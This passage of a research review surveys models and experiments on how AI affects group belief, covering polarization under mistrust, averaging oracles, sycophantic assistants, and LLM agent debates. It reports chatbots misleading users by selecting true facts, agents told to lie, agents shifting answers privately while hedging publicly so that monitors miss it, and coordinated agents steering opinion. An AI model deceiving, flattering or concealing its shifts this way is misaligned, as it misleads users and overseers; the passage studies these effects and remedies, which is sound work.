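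Real users don't know how often a chatbot selects, so Chandra and colleagues simulated informed users, who know how it selects and estimate how often from its answers. These users became certain of something false much less often than unsuspecting users did. But when the chatbot selected at least a fifth of the time, they still did so significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot limited to true statements was more dangerous to informed users than one that could make things up, probably because selection among real facts is harder to detect.

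Bayes' rule limits this danger. An informed user who starts at 50 per cent confidence in the falsehood can reach 99 per cent in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the rates of selection she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Even a very small increase affects many people when a billion use chatbots, as Chandra and colleagues point out. But their result gives stronger support for telling users how a chatbot selects what it shares than the paper's title suggests.

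Listeners can also correct for tailored selection by comparing what they were told. Suppose an AI gives people who favour A the five unfavourable studies from the running example, and gives people who favour B all the favourable ones. Neither group hears about the studies with exactly five successes, but those would not change anyone's credence. If the two groups exchanged their studies and counted each one once, they would have all the evidence that matters. Exchanging only their conclusions would not be enough, because each group's confidence would reflect the studies the AI had chosen for it.

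## Does AI participation divide a group or bring it to agreement?

Reducing division in a group doesn't always make its beliefs more accurate. Two groups that get different evidence from an AI can become certain of opposite things, but a group that gets one shared answer may agree on something false. Suppose B is the better option in a bandit problem. Ten people whose credences that B is better range from .3 to .7 may disagree only temporarily, whereas five at .99 and five at .2 who ignore each other are polarized. An AI that moved the first five down to .2 would end the division, but all ten would then wrongly doubt that B is better.

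### Distrust of people who disagree

In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, a group can polarize even if no participant is biased or selective, because people discount results from those whose beliefs are far from their own. O'Connor and Weatherall consider this habit reasonable, because someone with an apparently false belief seems to have judged evidence badly before.

Their real-world example is the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Most doctors point to randomised trials in which long courses of antibiotics didn't help. Others cite the patients they have treated, and studies in which animals still tested positive after intensive treatment. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same papers, but the first suspects quackery and the second suspects industry influence.

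Listeners in the model use Jeffrey's rule, like the distrustful people in Ball and colleagues' simulations, but their confidence r that a report is true now depends on who made it:

r = 1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − p)

Here d is the distance between the two people's credences, m is the strength of mistrust, and p is how likely the listener thought the result was before hearing the report. If the credences are equal, r is 1 and the listener accepts the report completely. Once m × d reaches 1, r equals p and the report no longer changes the listener's credence. If m is 2, this happens when the credences are .5 apart.

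Suppose B succeeds 60 per cent of the time, m is 2, and an optimist with a credence of .60 gets seven successes in ten trials. The optimist moves to .88. A sceptic who starts at .30 moves to .45, but would have moved to .68 if she had fully trusted the report. She is now further from the optimist than before but still listens, and more good results will gradually bring her above .5. A sceptic who starts at .20 moves only to .27. She is now .61 away from the optimist, so she ignores all the optimist's later results. If she had fully trusted the report, she would have moved to .56 and started testing B herself.

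Half of all runs end in polarization, but the share depends heavily on m. When m is 1 or less, the group always reaches agreement, although at 1 this takes two to three times as long as with full trust. Above 1, stable camps become possible, and with strong enough mistrust they form in almost every run, even when B is obviously better. Stronger mistrust also leaves more people with the false belief, because the people they ignore are the ones testing B. In another version of the model, people treat a report from someone whose beliefs are very distant from their own as a reason to believe the opposite. Polarization is then slightly more common, and the sceptics' credences fall below .01.

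The exact formula matters little as long as influence falls to zero at some distance. If some influence always remains, the camps eventually merge, but this can take so long that the split is effectively permanent.

An honest AI that was confident in B would have no more influence on the distant sceptic than the optimist has. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking neutral researchers to review the evidence on Lyme disease, and an AI could perhaps do something similar. Under their formula, an AI with a credence of .50 that reported seven successes in ten would move the sceptic from .27 to .48, and a second such report would move her to .81. So an AI that presents evidence without a verdict might influence people who would ignore a more confident one. This works only if the sceptic believes the AI is neutral.

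### How opinions on unrelated questions line up

People usually judge one another on more than one question. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, let people work on two unrelated bandit problems at once and base trust on the combined distance between their beliefs:

d = √(d₁² + d₂²)

Suppose m is 2 and two people differ by .30 on whether a vaccine is safe and by .45 on whether a modified crop is safe. On either question alone, they would be close enough to listen to each other, but their combined distance is .54, so they ignore each other on both questions.

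In Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations, people's opinions on two unrelated questions became more strongly correlated when they listened to the same colleagues on both than when they judged trust separately for each question. Which opinions ended up together varied from run to run. When a group had already split over one question, a new question tended to divide it along the same line. They note that the existing split could equally be by political party or some other identity. With very strong mistrust, the correlation weakens because the group breaks into four camps, one for each combination of opinions.

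True beliefs again become rarer as mistrust grows, but this effect depends partly on how people combine their disagreements across questions. If they judged each other by the question they most closely agreed on, each new topic would give them another chance to find common ground.

This choice of rule could matter a great deal for a general-purpose AI because it answers questions on almost every topic. Under the combined-distance rule, someone who thought the AI was wrong about immigration would also discount what it reported about vaccines. Under the other rule, one shared opinion could be enough for that person to listen to it. The model can't show which rule people apply to an AI, if they apply either.

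### An oracle that averages everyone's opinion

Distrust can also divide people who exchange opinions without evidence. In models of bounded confidence, people average their opinions, as in DeGroot averaging, but only with people whose opinions are within a fixed distance, ε, of their own. Suppose five people have opinions of .10, .20, .50, .80 and .90, and ε is .15. The lowest two settle at .15 and the highest two at .85, while the person in the middle stays at .50. These three opinions differ by more than ε, so the group stays divided.

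Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, adds an AI that answers every question with the plain average of the community's opinions:

next opinion = β × oracle + (1 − β) × (α × truth + (1 − α) × average of nearby opinions)

Here β is a person's reliance on the oracle, and α is the weight they give to evidence about the true value. People without such evidence have an α of zero. In the simulations, 500 people start with opinions spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true value is .8.

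If people have only the oracle and always use it, they all converge on .5, the average of their starting opinions, even when they give the oracle just 1 per cent of the weight. About a fifth of them start within .1 of the truth, but none end up that close. If people use the oracle only when its answer is within ε of their own opinion, they usually remain in separate camps.

When everyone has some evidence, everyone reaches the truth with or without the oracle. Rodrigo expected the oracle to speed this up, but it sometimes slowed it down, especially when people gave little weight to evidence and a lot to the oracle. When the weight on evidence (α) is .01 and the weight on the oracle (β) is .32, opinions quickly gather around the oracle's answer and then move slowly towards the truth, .8. According to the equations, the remaining error then halves about every 134 rounds, compared with every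 69 rounds without the oracle. The delay occurs because the oracle takes weight away from the evidence and its average is always slightly out of date.

The oracle is most useful when only some people have evidence. Without it, informed people who give their evidence a lot of weight move towards the truth so quickly that they lose contact with the rest, and the group splits. If everyone always uses the oracle, the informed people raise its average, which raises everyone else's opinion. Even with only 5 per cent of people informed, the whole community reached the truth when it gave the oracle enough weight. Any weight above zero would probably be enough eventually, since under the model's equations opinions can stop moving only when everyone holds the true value. A low weight may make opinions move so slowly that the simulation stops first, because Rodrigo ended each run soon after opinions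 had almost stopped changing.

People were about equally accurate whether the oracle averaged everyone's opinions or only those of informed people. An oracle that averaged only informed people's opinions always reached the truth, but if people consulted it only when it nearly agreed with them, many ignored it and stayed wrong. The choice of whose opinions to average matters much more for the learning gap in the aggregator model, where no new evidence can correct a bad average.

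These results favour a shared AI when at least some people keep checking their beliefs against the world and the others are willing to hear an answer they don't like. But a shared AI's own bias can also lead people to agree on a wrong answer. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models this with a single fixed AI that alters the opinions people exchange. In the model, the direction of the AI's bias affects which opinion the group settles on.

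### Personal assistants that lean towards their users

A personal assistant that only repeated its user's opinion would leave the camps in Rodrigo's model where they were. Real assistants are less extreme, but there are reasons to expect them to lean towards their users. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), an experiment with 1,000 people, participants preferred assistants that shared their opinions and found them more trustworthy and persuasive. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personal information about users, even basic demographic details, makes models more open to those users' opinions in debates.

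Such assistants could divide people who begin with the same belief. The users in Chandra and colleagues' simulations all start undecided, but they could split into opposing camps if they never compared what their chatbots had told them.

In the largest experiment on this question, discussing decisions with an AI brought people who disagreed closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks that included investing, forecasting share prices and dividing money with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided either after discussing the decision with an AI or without one. The AI gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, but the discussions still narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations.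 Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent had expected the gap to widen.

Slanted advice can bring people closer together. Suppose one person's estimate is 70, another's is 30, and the best estimate is 50. An AI that slants its advice towards each user's opinion tells the first person 55 and the second 45. If both move halfway to the advice, they end up at 62.5 and 37.5, and the gap between them falls from 40 to 25. The advice would push them further apart only if the two recommended estimates differed by more than 40. If both people knew about the slant and corrected for it, they would treat the advice as 50, and the gap would fall to 20.

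Conlon and Schwardmann offer a similar explanation. AI advice made people more accurate in tasks with a correct answer, and opinions converged more when the AI stated more facts and more opposing arguments. An AI instructed to be more agreeable brought opinions together less, but it didn't leave them significantly further apart than those of people who had no AI. People also liked this version less. So although participants in Eder and colleagues' experiment preferred an AI that agreed with them, people may not want one that agrees more than current models do.

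This is good evidence that not every agreeable AI divides its users. But each person had only one conversation about each decision, and participants didn't talk to one another, so the experiment can't rule out the slow spiral in Chandra and colleagues' model, or a split that develops when people choose both friends and assistants for agreeing with them.

In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, with language models playing all the people. The AI agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral, and it sometimes received a person's profile or answer. Having the profile increased the AI's influence when it agreed or disagreed. A neutral AI had more influence in groups of similar people than in mixed groups, possibly because similar people otherwise hear little except their own views. Grisold and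 Schneider present these results as hypotheses for later tests.

An assistant can also reduce hostility without changing anyone's position. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that after political conversations with an AI that defied partisan expectations, people disliked the other side less and thought the two sides were closer together. Their own views on the issues became neither stronger nor more moderate. They were less satisfied with these conversations than with ones where an AI from their own side agreed with them, and they were less willing to have another. A company that wants people to return may therefore have little reason to offer such an assistant.

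### Drift in debates between AI agents

Simulations with language models can include arguments, which the formulas above leave out. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 language model agents debate the ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Each agent began by strongly agreeing or strongly disagreeing that it is. In each round, every agent heard an argument from a neighbour and could accept, reject or ignore it. Accepting moved the agent one step towards the neighbour on a seven-point scale, and rejecting moved it one step away.

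The researchers varied the size of the two camps and how often agents had neighbours from the other camp. Agents running on a small Llama model drifted towards agreeing that the ship is the same. When every link joined agents from opposite camps, this happened even if only 10 of the 100 had agreed at the start. When links existed only within camps, much of the original division remained. Agents running on a small Gemma model barely changed their views in any of these conditions. When the researchers told them what their neighbours thought, they began to change their views, mostly towards agreement if the camps were well mixed.

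A small difference in how readily agents accept arguments could produce such a drift. Suppose an agent accepts 60 per cent of arguments for a statement and 50 per cent of those against it, and ignores the rest. After hearing fifty of each, it will on average have moved five more steps up than down, almost the whole scale. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) describes an earlier study that traced agreement in such debates to an imbalance between accepting and rejecting rather than to flattery. Pressure to conform can then turn a slight leaning into a consensus, according to the theory and tests in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026). Mixing different models can leave the group in partial agreement instead.

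Some of the drift in agents' opinions occurs without debate. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), agents working alone lost 44 per cent of the diversity in their opinions. Groups lost more and became more extreme, while the solitary agents became less extreme. Researchers who simulate groups without solitary agents for comparison will therefore attribute too much of the convergence to social influence.

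Opinion drift among AI agents is weak evidence about people, because changing the model can change the result even when nothing else changes. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes tests in which agents had to defend opposite sides of a question. Agents using GPT-4.1 mostly stayed in two separate camps, while those using Claude Opus 5 largely abandoned their assigned positions under pressure from the others. The simulation alone can't show which model, if either, resembles people.

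In models of human opinion, a committed minority typically pulls the population towards its own position, but *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that stubborn language model agents mainly prevented agreement and had little effect on the average opinion. It concludes that the model's own bias and the wording of the prompt drive the outcome. The title is too strong, though, since the mixing of the two camps clearly mattered for the Llama agents in Cau and colleagues' debates.

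Agreement among such agents can also hide a loss of information. Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, combined language model agents with simple numerical ones that average their neighbours' opinions with their own starting position. The agents' starting opinions came from online comments about gun control and abortion. Populations of only language model agents ended less polarized than purely numerical ones, largely because the language model agents gave up their starting positions. If those positions had reflected private evidence, the group would have lost some of it. Clusters of like-minded neighbours formed in every mixture, because each agent kept choosing the five others whose opinions were closest to its own starting position.

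These results don't show whether debate made the agents more accurate, since the ship of Theseus puzzle has no agreed answer and the studies of gun control and abortion measured only opinions. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* notes that studies of this kind had not measured both a group's polarization and its performance on a task. A better test would have agents debate statements known to be true and, in separate runs, the negations of those statements. Agents that follow the evidence should accept only the true statements, while agents that merely drift towards agreement would accept both. Running the same debates with people would show whether they drift too.

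## What happens when language models themselves are the inquirers?

Several recent experiments gave groups of language model agents questions with known answers, so researchers could measure whether discussion brought the groups closer to the truth. Because every member is an AI, researchers can control what information each one receives and record everything it writes. Groups of honest agents often did well at combining evidence that was spread among them. But a single member that kept asserting something false could mislead much of a group, and its influence could last after it had left.

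### Combining scattered evidence

In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five agents 120 short stories in which characters move an object from place to place. Each agent played one character and knew only what that character had seen. No agent had seen every move, but together they had seen enough to work out where the object ended up. All five agents in a group ran on the same model, which was GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5.

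Before the agents communicated, no group had a majority for the right place, and more than three quarters of the votes were "unknown". After they exchanged reports of what they had seen, about 62 per cent of groups did. Three rounds of discussion raised this to 72.5 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from sharing observations rather than discussing them. Most of the groups that failed reached no agreement, and few agreed on a wrong place.

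Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues, in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, tested whether agents' beliefs change as a mathematical rule predicts. Under this rule, each agent updates on a private clue by Bayes' rule, then averages the logarithm of its odds with those of its neighbours. If one agent has a credence of .90 (odds of 9) and another has .50 (odds of 1), equal weights give both odds of 3, or a credence of .75. DeGroot averaging would give .70.

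Networks of 12 and 23 agents, all running on gpt-oss-120b, had to work out which of three films a series of words described. Each agent got one new word per round for 15 rounds, and in the larger network some words described the wrong film. Averaged over ten runs, the agents' beliefs stayed close to the rule's predictions and settled on the right film, *Pulp Fiction*.

The prompts made this result more likely because they separated the two steps, as the rule does, and gave neighbours' beliefs as numbers. The experiment therefore shows how agents combine probabilities when asked to, which may differ from how they respond to arguments. The rule wastes evidence, as DeGroot averaging does, so a group that follows it reaches the truth only because new clues keep arriving.

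*Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang, 2025) describes a larger experiment, in which 100 agents running on Llama-3.1-8B answered questions about novels, news and facts that had changed since the model's training. The researchers gave 35 agents a text containing the answer and distributed correct, misleading, incomplete or empty texts among the rest at random. After ten rounds, more agents answered correctly if they could send messages of 100 tokens, roughly 75 words, than if they could exchange only answers: 70 per cent against 54 for novels, 66 against 59 for news, and 54 against 46 for changed facts. The results varied so much, especially when agents exchanged only answers, that the size of the benefit is uncertain.

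More agents ended up right when the correct texts went to influential members, or when a stronger model held the best-connected positions. Zollman found that inequality in the number of links made no difference in the bandit model, but all his inquirers were equally capable and drew evidence from the same source. Who has the largest audience matters when members differ in what they know. Increasing the group from 100 to 500 agents did not make a larger share of them right, whereas larger groups in bandit simulations are more reliable. This is probably because each extra inquirer in a bandit simulation runs new trials, while the extra agents here only read more copies of the same kinds of text.

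Das and Roy (2026), in *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error*, varied influence and ability separately. Their agents ran on open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. Each agent first answered alone and then took part in repeated exchanges. The table shows the change in the group's accuracy, in percentage points, during those exchanges.

| Group | School mathematics | Questions from many subjects | Graduate-level science | Household tasks in a text-based world |
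|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied models and reasoning styles | +0.5 | +2.0 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Most able members have most influence | +3.5 | +5.0 | +0.1 | +3.9 |
| Influence unrelated to ability | −1.1 | −1.9 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| Least able members have most influence | −2.8 | −5.4 | −0.8 | −1.8 |

Variety alone added little, consistent with the earlier results on choosing teams. Influence was about equally concentrated in the second and fourth rows, so hierarchy can help or harm depending on who is at the top. Agents generally accepted strong evidence from anyone, but gave weak or wrong evidence more weight when it came from a high-status source.

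Das and Roy could put the most capable agents in charge because they had measured each agent's ability on questions with known answers. A group working on an open question would have to rely on its members' track records on similar questions, as people do in Douven and Kriegeskorte's simulation.

### What changes an agent's answer

Giving agents professional titles seems to affect group agreement less than including models with specialist training. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026), 48 agents judged 20 statements about what drugs treat, such as the true statement that terbutaline treats asthma. In each of ten rounds, an agent saw how many of its neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure, and what their roles were. Across 2,560 runs, labels such as "mathematician" or "chemist" changed how individual agents revised their beliefs but had little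 effect on how far the group agreed. Introducing models with extra training in fields such as medicine or chemistry changed group agreement substantially. In the first version of the study, which had half as many runs, Savcisens and colleagues reported that specialist models more than doubled the shift in consensus.

Consensus in this study means the share of agents that give the most common answer, whether or not it is true, so the result doesn't show that specialists made groups more accurate. Part of the effect may also be because different models disagree more at the start, which leaves more room for agreement to grow.

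Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, tried to predict a group's behaviour from measurements of a single agent. More than 31,000 separate queries to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced a simple equation:

log-odds of answering correctly = effect of the claim's wording + effect of the agent's current answer + effect of the messages it reads

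Fukushima then predicted how groups of 32 such agents would judge claims about the climate. The equation implied that if agents read on average fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 agents' messages, a group could no longer settle on the wrong answer, however many members started out wrong. Limited communication would protect the group, as in the Zollman effect.

The prediction failed. In 1,414 group discussions, the correct side won less than half the time from every initial split of opinion. Even when three quarters of the agents started on the correct side, that side won only 28 to 45 per cent of the time.

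The first term of the equation was wrong because Fukushima had measured the effect of wording on a different set of claims. If that term is −1, for example, an agent that has read nothing answers correctly only 27 per cent of the time. With the correct value for each claim, the same equation reproduced the results. Fukushima also reversed the wording of claims and found that the Llama model was biased towards accepting them, whether they were true or false. The method worked better on a second small model, where predictions matched the outcomes in 15 of 16 conditions. A 70-billion-parameter model showed no detectable bias towards accepting claims.

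Fukushima also analysed records of 6,400 earlier group discussions among agents running on four other models. Messages supporting the correct answer had about the same influence as messages supporting a wrong one. So these agents apparently did not recognise good arguments, and a group's success depended mainly on its members' initial beliefs.

The number of contacts an agent hears from also affects what it does. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents, running on a small Mistral model, that decided whether to share political posts. An agent shared a post at most 1 per cent of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts had. A rule based only on the fraction of contacts who had shared a post makes the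 same prediction in both cases, and it mispredicted how far posts spread, especially when some agents had many more contacts than others. The study measured sharing, not belief, and its prompt told agents to maximise engagement.

### One member with a false story

In the other half of their experiment, Yan and colleagues told one agent that had seen the object's final move to lie about it. The share of groups in which at least three of the other four agents chose the right place fell from 72.5 to 14.2 per cent. About half of the failed groups agreed on the wrong place the liar had suggested, and the rest reached no agreement. Grok-4.5 did best when everyone was honest and worst when one agent lied.

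False testimony made GPT-5.5 groups less accurate than missing testimony did. When the fifth agent left without testifying, the others still found the right place in 93 of 120 stories. When it gave false testimony and then left, they found it in only 37. An honest agent had seen the same final move and said so, and the others referred to its report about as often as to the false one. But by the last round, they accepted the false report in 70.7 per cent of their statements and the true one in only 25.4 per cent.

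This doesn't necessarily mean the agents reasoned badly. In a third of the stories, the liar invented a further move after the real last one. An honest witness who had already left could not contradict this, so a careful reasoner who assumed everyone was honest would also have chosen the wrong place. The agents' main mistake may have been to take every report at face value, as policy makers do in the propaganda model.

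*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou et al., 2026) compared what agents said in a discussion with what they answered in private. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and up to three of them kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked every honest agent the question separately and hid its answer from the others. They used six models and 143 questions.

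| Members asserting the false answer | Honest agents giving it privately at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| One | 44.8% |
| Three | 60.5% |

With three such members, honest agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6 per cent of their turns after hearing it, but supported it publicly in only 19.7 per cent. Agents that had privately switched often hedged in the discussion or ignored the claim. People under pressure from a majority tend to do the opposite, agreeing in public while privately keeping their own view. Someone who monitored only the discussion would therefore greatly underestimate how many agents had changed their answers.

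When the researchers asked explicitly for an agent's own view, the share of false answers in the final round fell only from 58.8 to 53.1 per cent, which suggests that the agents were not just reporting what the group had concluded. But these were beliefs only in a narrow sense, because an agent that lost access to the conversation would presumably return to its original answer. The agents almost never gave the false answer before a discussion began, and each private question came with the last five rounds of discussion.

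Other honest agents gave little protection. An honest agent alone with one persistent member ended up with the false answer 45.6 per cent of the time, compared with 39.3 per cent in a group of ten, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agents that still held the right answer contradicted the false one in only 61.9 per cent of their turns, and agents that had switched to the false answer helped to persuade others. With three persistent members, an agent's chance of switching in a given round was 9 per cent if no other honest agent had switched and 66 per cent if at least five had.

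Coordinated agents can also shift a group's opinions. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) added 80 agents with a fixed position to 200 agents that imitated real Reddit users. Opposition to capitalism rose by 33.2 percentage points and opposition to abortion by 12.5, but opposition to feminism rose by only 0.5. On abortion, adding 20 agents had no detectable effect. A few persistent members may sway a group more on an obscure factual question, because the others have no firm view to defend. The topics in this experiment have no known right answers, so it shows that a coordinated minority can steer a group but not how often the group would end up wrong.

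### Why removing a belief is harder than preventing it

A false claim can continue to spread after its source stops promoting it. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 540 false claims and assigned one agent in each group of six to promote one of them. The agents exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a small simulated web. Honest agents that accepted a claim also published articles supporting it, which others could find.

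When asked without any discussion, the ten models accepted between 0 and 9.1 per cent of the claims. After ten rounds of discussion, the share of honest agents that accepted a claim, averaged across three network structures, ranged from 35.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 94.5 per cent for Qwen3-32B. For GPT-5.5, it was 50.4 per cent. The network structure had little effect on how many agents finally accepted a claim, perhaps because all the agents could search the same web.

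In another test on two small models, the promoter left after round 5. By round 10, acceptance had changed by at most 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility. Acceptance was at most 2.6 points higher when the promoter stayed, so staying made little difference.

The agents had little reason to change their minds, however. The claims were about invented things that none of the original web pages mentioned, so the agents could find articles that supported the claims but none that contradicted them. This is more like researching a newly launched product, for which the seller may provide most of the information, than researching a medical question that independent researchers have studied for years.

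Beliefs of this kind can show hysteresis, meaning that a group's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Suppose each agent accepts a claim once 40 per cent of its peers believe it, and drops it only when fewer than 10 per cent do. If committed believers join until they make up 40 per cent of the group, everyone else accepts the claim. If the committed believers then leave, each remaining agent's peers all still believe the claim, so no agent drops it. The group now accepts a claim it rejected at first, even though it again has no committed believers.

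*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) describes experiments with groups of 30 agents running on a small Qwen model. The agents judged claims about the next day's temperature in Boston. Banerjee and Moghaddas gradually increased the share of committed agents, which never abandoned a claim, and then reduced it to zero. Once the group had agreed on the claim, every agent kept believing it even when no committed agents remained.

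The area between the rising and falling paths, which measures the hysteresis, was .067 for a plausible temperature and .252 for an implausible one. Implausible claims needed more pressure to take hold, but then lasted just as well. A small Mistral model and claims about commuting times gave similar results.

Claims also spread further in a clustered network, where an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of one another. They reached 67 per cent of agents on average, compared with 43 per cent in a random network with the same number of links. An agent that needs several endorsements is more likely to get them from a close-knit group. A ring-like structure, which protects inquirers in the bandit model, can therefore help a claim spread when agents need several neighbours to endorse it before they accept it.

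The strength of these effects depends on the agents' instructions. The standard prompt described agents as tending to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, unless it is clearly false. Agents told to be highly sceptical and independent never accepted the claims. The results therefore apply to groups that conform to this degree, which depends largely on the prompt. Lock-in also takes time. In the abortion discussions that He and colleagues simulated, removing the coordinated agents after 10 of 50 rounds left an effect of about 1 percentage point, compared with 5.5 points when they were removed after 30 rounds.

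### Corrections, caution and tracing sources

Yu and colleagues compared four remedies in fully connected groups. Two applied from the beginning, and two began after the promoter had left.

| Remedy | Began | Agents accepting the claim | Claims accepted by every honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to think independently and judge the evidence | At the start | 79.7% | 76.3% |
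| "Official" label on the original web pages | At the start | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| Articles refuting the claim | Round 6 | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Correction sent to every agent | Round 6 | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The label probably did little because the official pages had no information about the claim. The corrections worked much better, but somebody first had to know the claim was false. Corrections are therefore useful when an outside authority has settled a question, and much less useful when the group is still trying to answer it.

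More cautious agents can prevent agreement on a falsehood without finding the truth. Yan and colleagues added three observers who had seen none of the events and only read the discussion. The observers reached a majority for the false place in 18 runs, while the participants did so in 51, but the observers found the right place about as often as the participants. When the observers joined the discussion, the whole group reached 90 per cent fewer false majorities, but also fewer true ones. Adding observers is therefore worthwhile if a wrong decision is worse than no decision.

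Das and Roy tested a rule that gives less weight to a source's status when that status conflicts with the available evidence. The rule weakened the effect of status and recovered much of the accuracy that groups lost when their least able members were in charge. It doesn't help when the evidence itself is false.

Other researchers propose tracing each claim to its first source, so that agents don't mistake repetition for confirmation. In the bandit example, a single report of seven successes in ten justifies a credence of .69, but a listener who hears it from three agents and treats the three reports as independent ends up at about .92. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with misleading arrangements of true fragments, acceptance of the rumours stayed above 50 per cent even after a majority vote or a review by a judge who could see the original material.

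*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a prototype that addresses this problem. The prototype groups reports that come from the same original source and limits how far an agent can shift its belief based on how much evidence the agent has verified. An agent with strong evidence can still change its belief substantially, including to correct an earlier mistake.

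A claim can be traced to its source only if the record of where it came from survives every retelling. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes five checks on each agent's output, including whether it keeps the source, the evidence and the record of earlier steps, but the resulting score covers one step at a time. If each step had an independent 95 per cent chance of preserving the record, only about 77 per cent of records would survive five steps. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), none of the benchmarks it catalogues evaluates the complete chain.

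Even perfect tracing would only partly solve the problem in Yan and colleagues' stories. It would show that many statements came from one witness, which should reduce their combined weight. But that witness was a first-hand source, and nothing in the record would show that it was lying. At one point the observers did go back to the original testimony, which made them more cautious but no better at telling the true report from the false one. Finding a false source also requires independent evidence or a record of the source's past accuracy.

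### How well the formal models fit

Averaging models explain several of these results. The agents in the film experiment combined beliefs by a method closely related to DeGroot averaging. Averaging also explains why a group does worse when its least able members have the most influence, and why beliefs stay where they are after a source leaves, since nothing in the averaging moves them back towards the truth. But it predicts that one member who never changes its opinion will eventually win over everyone it can reach. In the experiment by Huang, Zou and colleagues, even with three such members, the share of false private answers rose quickly and then levelled off at between 31 and 76 per cent, depending on the language model. Averaging models also usually assume that people say what they believe, which these agents often did not.

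The bandit model is harder to assess because none of these experiments gave agents a bandit problem, so they don't show whether the Zollman effect occurs among language model agents. The false beliefs in these experiments may also last longer than they would among agents that can run tests. Yu and colleagues' agents could only read and discuss, so unlike the doctors in Holman and Bruner's drug model, they never got a result that might have corrected them.

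Most of the experiments on factual questions used groups of 5 to 100 agents, and some included few repeat runs. Huang, Zou and colleagues, for example, ran one conversation for each combination of question, model and number of persistent members. The deceptive agents were told to deceive, so the results show how much damage deception can do but not how often agents would deceive without being told to.

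Many of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and newer models are more capable than even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. More capable models will not necessarily be harder to mislead. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, average acceptance of false claims rose from 85.0 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 94.5 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter one. On one set of questions in Huang, Zou and colleagues' study, two models each answered 85 per cent correctly before the discussion. When three members asserted a false answer, one model abandoned 25 per cent of its correct answers and the other 80 per cent.

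## What has been observed in communities where people and AI inquire together?

Researchers can rerun a group of language model agents and read every member's private answer, but they have much less control over people. Most studies of mixed groups therefore measure something easier than accuracy, such as agreement, cooperation or the number of papers published. AI improved accuracy in the few experiments below that measured it. The clearest corrections of a community's beliefs come from mathematics, where a computer can check an answer whoever produced it.

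### Experiments with mixed groups

Even simple bots can help people coordinate. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) put 4,000 people into 230 networks with 20 positions each. Everyone had to choose a colour different from their neighbours' and could see only those neighbours. In most networks, bots filled three positions. When the bots held central positions and occasionally chose a colour at random, the median time to a solution fell by 55.6 per cent.

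Groups get stuck in this game when nobody can reduce the number of clashes by changing only their own colour. A random choice can break the deadlock, much as an exploring AI can lead a group back to the better option it has abandoned in a bandit problem. But players in the colour game have no fact to discover, since any arrangement without clashes is a solution.

Bots can also change who deals with whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had 1,024 people in 64 networks play a game in which cooperating meant giving something up to benefit others. Cooperation usually declines over time in such games, but it rose from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent when bots intervened in people's choice of partners. People who cooperate may share evidence more readily, but the experiment didn't test this because the players had no evidence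 to share.

The best-known experiment with an AI mediator measured agreement. Tessler et al. (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system called the Habermas Machine and tested it on 5,734 people in Britain. In small groups, each member wrote an opinion on a political or social question. The system drafted many group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and returned the one with the most predicted support. It then revised that statement in response to the members' criticisms.

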